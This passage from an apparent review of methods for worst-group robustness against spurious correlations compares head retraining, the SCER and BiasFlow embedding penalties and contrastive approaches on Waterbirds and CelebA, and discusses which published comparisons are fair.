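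Izmailov and colleagues also tested encoders that weren't trained on Waterbirds. A head on a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 88.2%, and one on a frozen ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached about 94%. Training the ConvNeXt on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. The larger ImageNet has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, so the encoder had already learned to recognize them. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of how well a method learns features. This weakens many results on contrastive losses, since papers most often report success with these losses on Waterbirds.

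On CelebA the encoder had more left to learn. The best frozen network reached 88.3%, and the best trained one 92.2%.

### Embedding penalties without contrastive pairs

If the encoder needs to change, it can be trained without comparing individual images. Two recent penalties use only each group's average embedding. Both train the whole network and require cue labels for the training set.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, introduce SCER. It computes two directions. The spurious direction is the average difference between groups of the same class with different cues, and the core direction is the average difference between groups with the same cue and different classes. Let $S$ and $K$ measure how strongly the head relies on each direction, including how far apart the groups lie along it. In the paper's theoretical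 model, the error on the worst group is typically

$$\Phi\bigl(\tfrac12 S-\tfrac12 K\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $K=3$ and $S=1$, the error is 16%. Removing the head's reliance on the cue, so that $S=0$, lowers it to 7%. SCER adds a weighted $S$ to Group DRO's loss and subtracts a weighted $K$.

SCER's worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The comparison lists Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, but Liu and colleagues reported 91.4%, so SCER's advantage there depends on which figure is used. An ablation on coloured digits is more informative because it removes only the penalty. At a 95% correlation, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. SCER had a larger lead over Group DRO at a 99% correlation, with 56.0% against 38.7%.

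The penalty in Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, is simpler. For each class $y$ it takes the average embeddings with and without the cue, $\mu_{y,1}$ and $\mu_{y,0}$, and minimizes their squared distance:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\frac{\lVert\mu_{y,1}-\mu_{y,0}\rVert^2}{d},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ the length of the embedding. Like a version of FairKL without the variances, it can reach zero while individual embeddings still reveal the cue.

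Adding the penalty to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 on CelebA. Deng and colleagues found a larger effect when they froze the CelebA encoders, discarded the heads and trained new ones on the original skewed data. They also trained a linear classifier to predict gender, the spurious cue, from the embeddings.

| Encoder's training | Original head, worst group | New head, worst group | Gender readable |
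|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| ERM with penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

Replacing group DRO's head removed almost all of its advantage, as expected from Izmailov and colleagues' results. The penalty preserved part of that advantage. New heads trained on group-balanced data had worst-group accuracies of roughly 79% to 84% on all the encoders, so the penalty matters mainly when the new head can't be trained on balanced data.

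The protection also weakened features that correlate with gender, and the accuracy of a classifier for lipstick on the Group DRO encoder fell from 88.4% to 67.8%. When Deng and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the whole Group DRO network, worst-group accuracy fell to about 44% even with the penalty. They did not compare the penalty with Correct-N-Contrast, EnD or SCER, so it isn't known whether contrastive pairs would protect the encoder better.

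### Which comparisons are fair?

Published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds mix several differences at once:

| Method | Encoder | Part trained on Waterbirds | Use of cue labels | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted logistic regression (Nadir and colleagues) | CLIP | Head | 40 images, the rest guessed | 79.4% |
| SpurCon | CLIP | Small network and head | Same, plus species labels | 87.1% |
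| Contrastive Adapters | Larger CLIP | Adapter | Validation, to choose settings | 86.9% |
| Head retraining | ResNet-50 | Head | Validation, to fit the head | 88.2% |
| Head retraining | ConvNeXt Large | Head | Validation, to fit the head | 94% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | ResNet-50 | Everything, then the head again | Validation, to fit the head | 92.9% |
| BiasFlow's penalty with Group DRO | ResNet-50 | Everything | All training images | 89.9% |
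| SCER | ResNet-50 | Everything | All training images | 91.2% |

Contrastive methods score lower than a linear head in the last column, but the heads that reached 88.2% and 94% were trained on validation images with true cue labels and groups of equal size, while SpurCon and the adapters relied on guessed labels. The choice of encoder can also affect accuracy more than the choice of method. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) fitted only the last layer on four frozen encoders, and ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across its settings. The paper notes that its figures aren't directly comparable with published ones.

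The fairest comparisons change one thing and keep the encoder and labels fixed. Zhang and Ré's ablation does this for the contrastive loss, and BiasFlow's results with and without the penalty do it for group averages. The comparison between SpurCon and reweighted logistic regression comes close to this standard on CheXpert and ISIC, but less so on Waterbirds because of the species labels. SpurCon's lead over Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining does not fairly measure the effect of the loss because those methods used an ImageNet ResNet-50. Nadir and colleagues also gave last-layer retraining guessed groups instead of true ones, which may explain why it scored 82.2% on Waterbirds rather than the published 92.9%.

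The data-efficiency comparison has the same problem. With only 100 training images from Waterbirds, Contrastive Adapters beat a leading method applied to a ResNet-50 by 42.6 points. The adapters only had to adjust CLIP's pretrained representations, while the other method trained an entire network on 100 images.

### When is the contrastive stage worth adding?

Retraining the head is the better starting point when the encoder is strong and a few hundred images have reliable cue labels. It takes minutes and has one setting to tune, and no fair comparison so far shows a contrastive stage improving on it. The missing experiment would compare a contrastive adapter with a reweighted head on the same embeddings, using the same true labels for both.

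The case for a contrastive stage is stronger when the groups are uncertain. On Waterbirds, it helped most when the groups came from CLIP's poor zero-shot guesses and less when they came from SpurCon's better ones. These results come from different methods, so the trend is only suggestive. Zhu and colleagues also show that improving the guesses is an alternative to changing the loss. A contrastive loss can also use information that a reweighted head doesn't, such as which scans belong to the same patient. SpurCon's results make this plausible, but its tests on real data don't separate the benefit of the identity labels from that of the loss.

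A balanced head protects only the task it was made for, not other tasks that reuse the encoder. BiasFlow's experiment suggests that changing the embedding can offer some protection when later heads are trained on skewed data. A contrastive loss might do the same, though nobody has run that test on the methods described here.

Neither remedy can do much when the frozen embedding lacks the class feature or already works well for every group. In the first case, no small module can recover the feature, so the encoder needs further training. In the second, which seemed to be true of LLaMA in the SCISSOR experiments, there is hardly anything left to gain.
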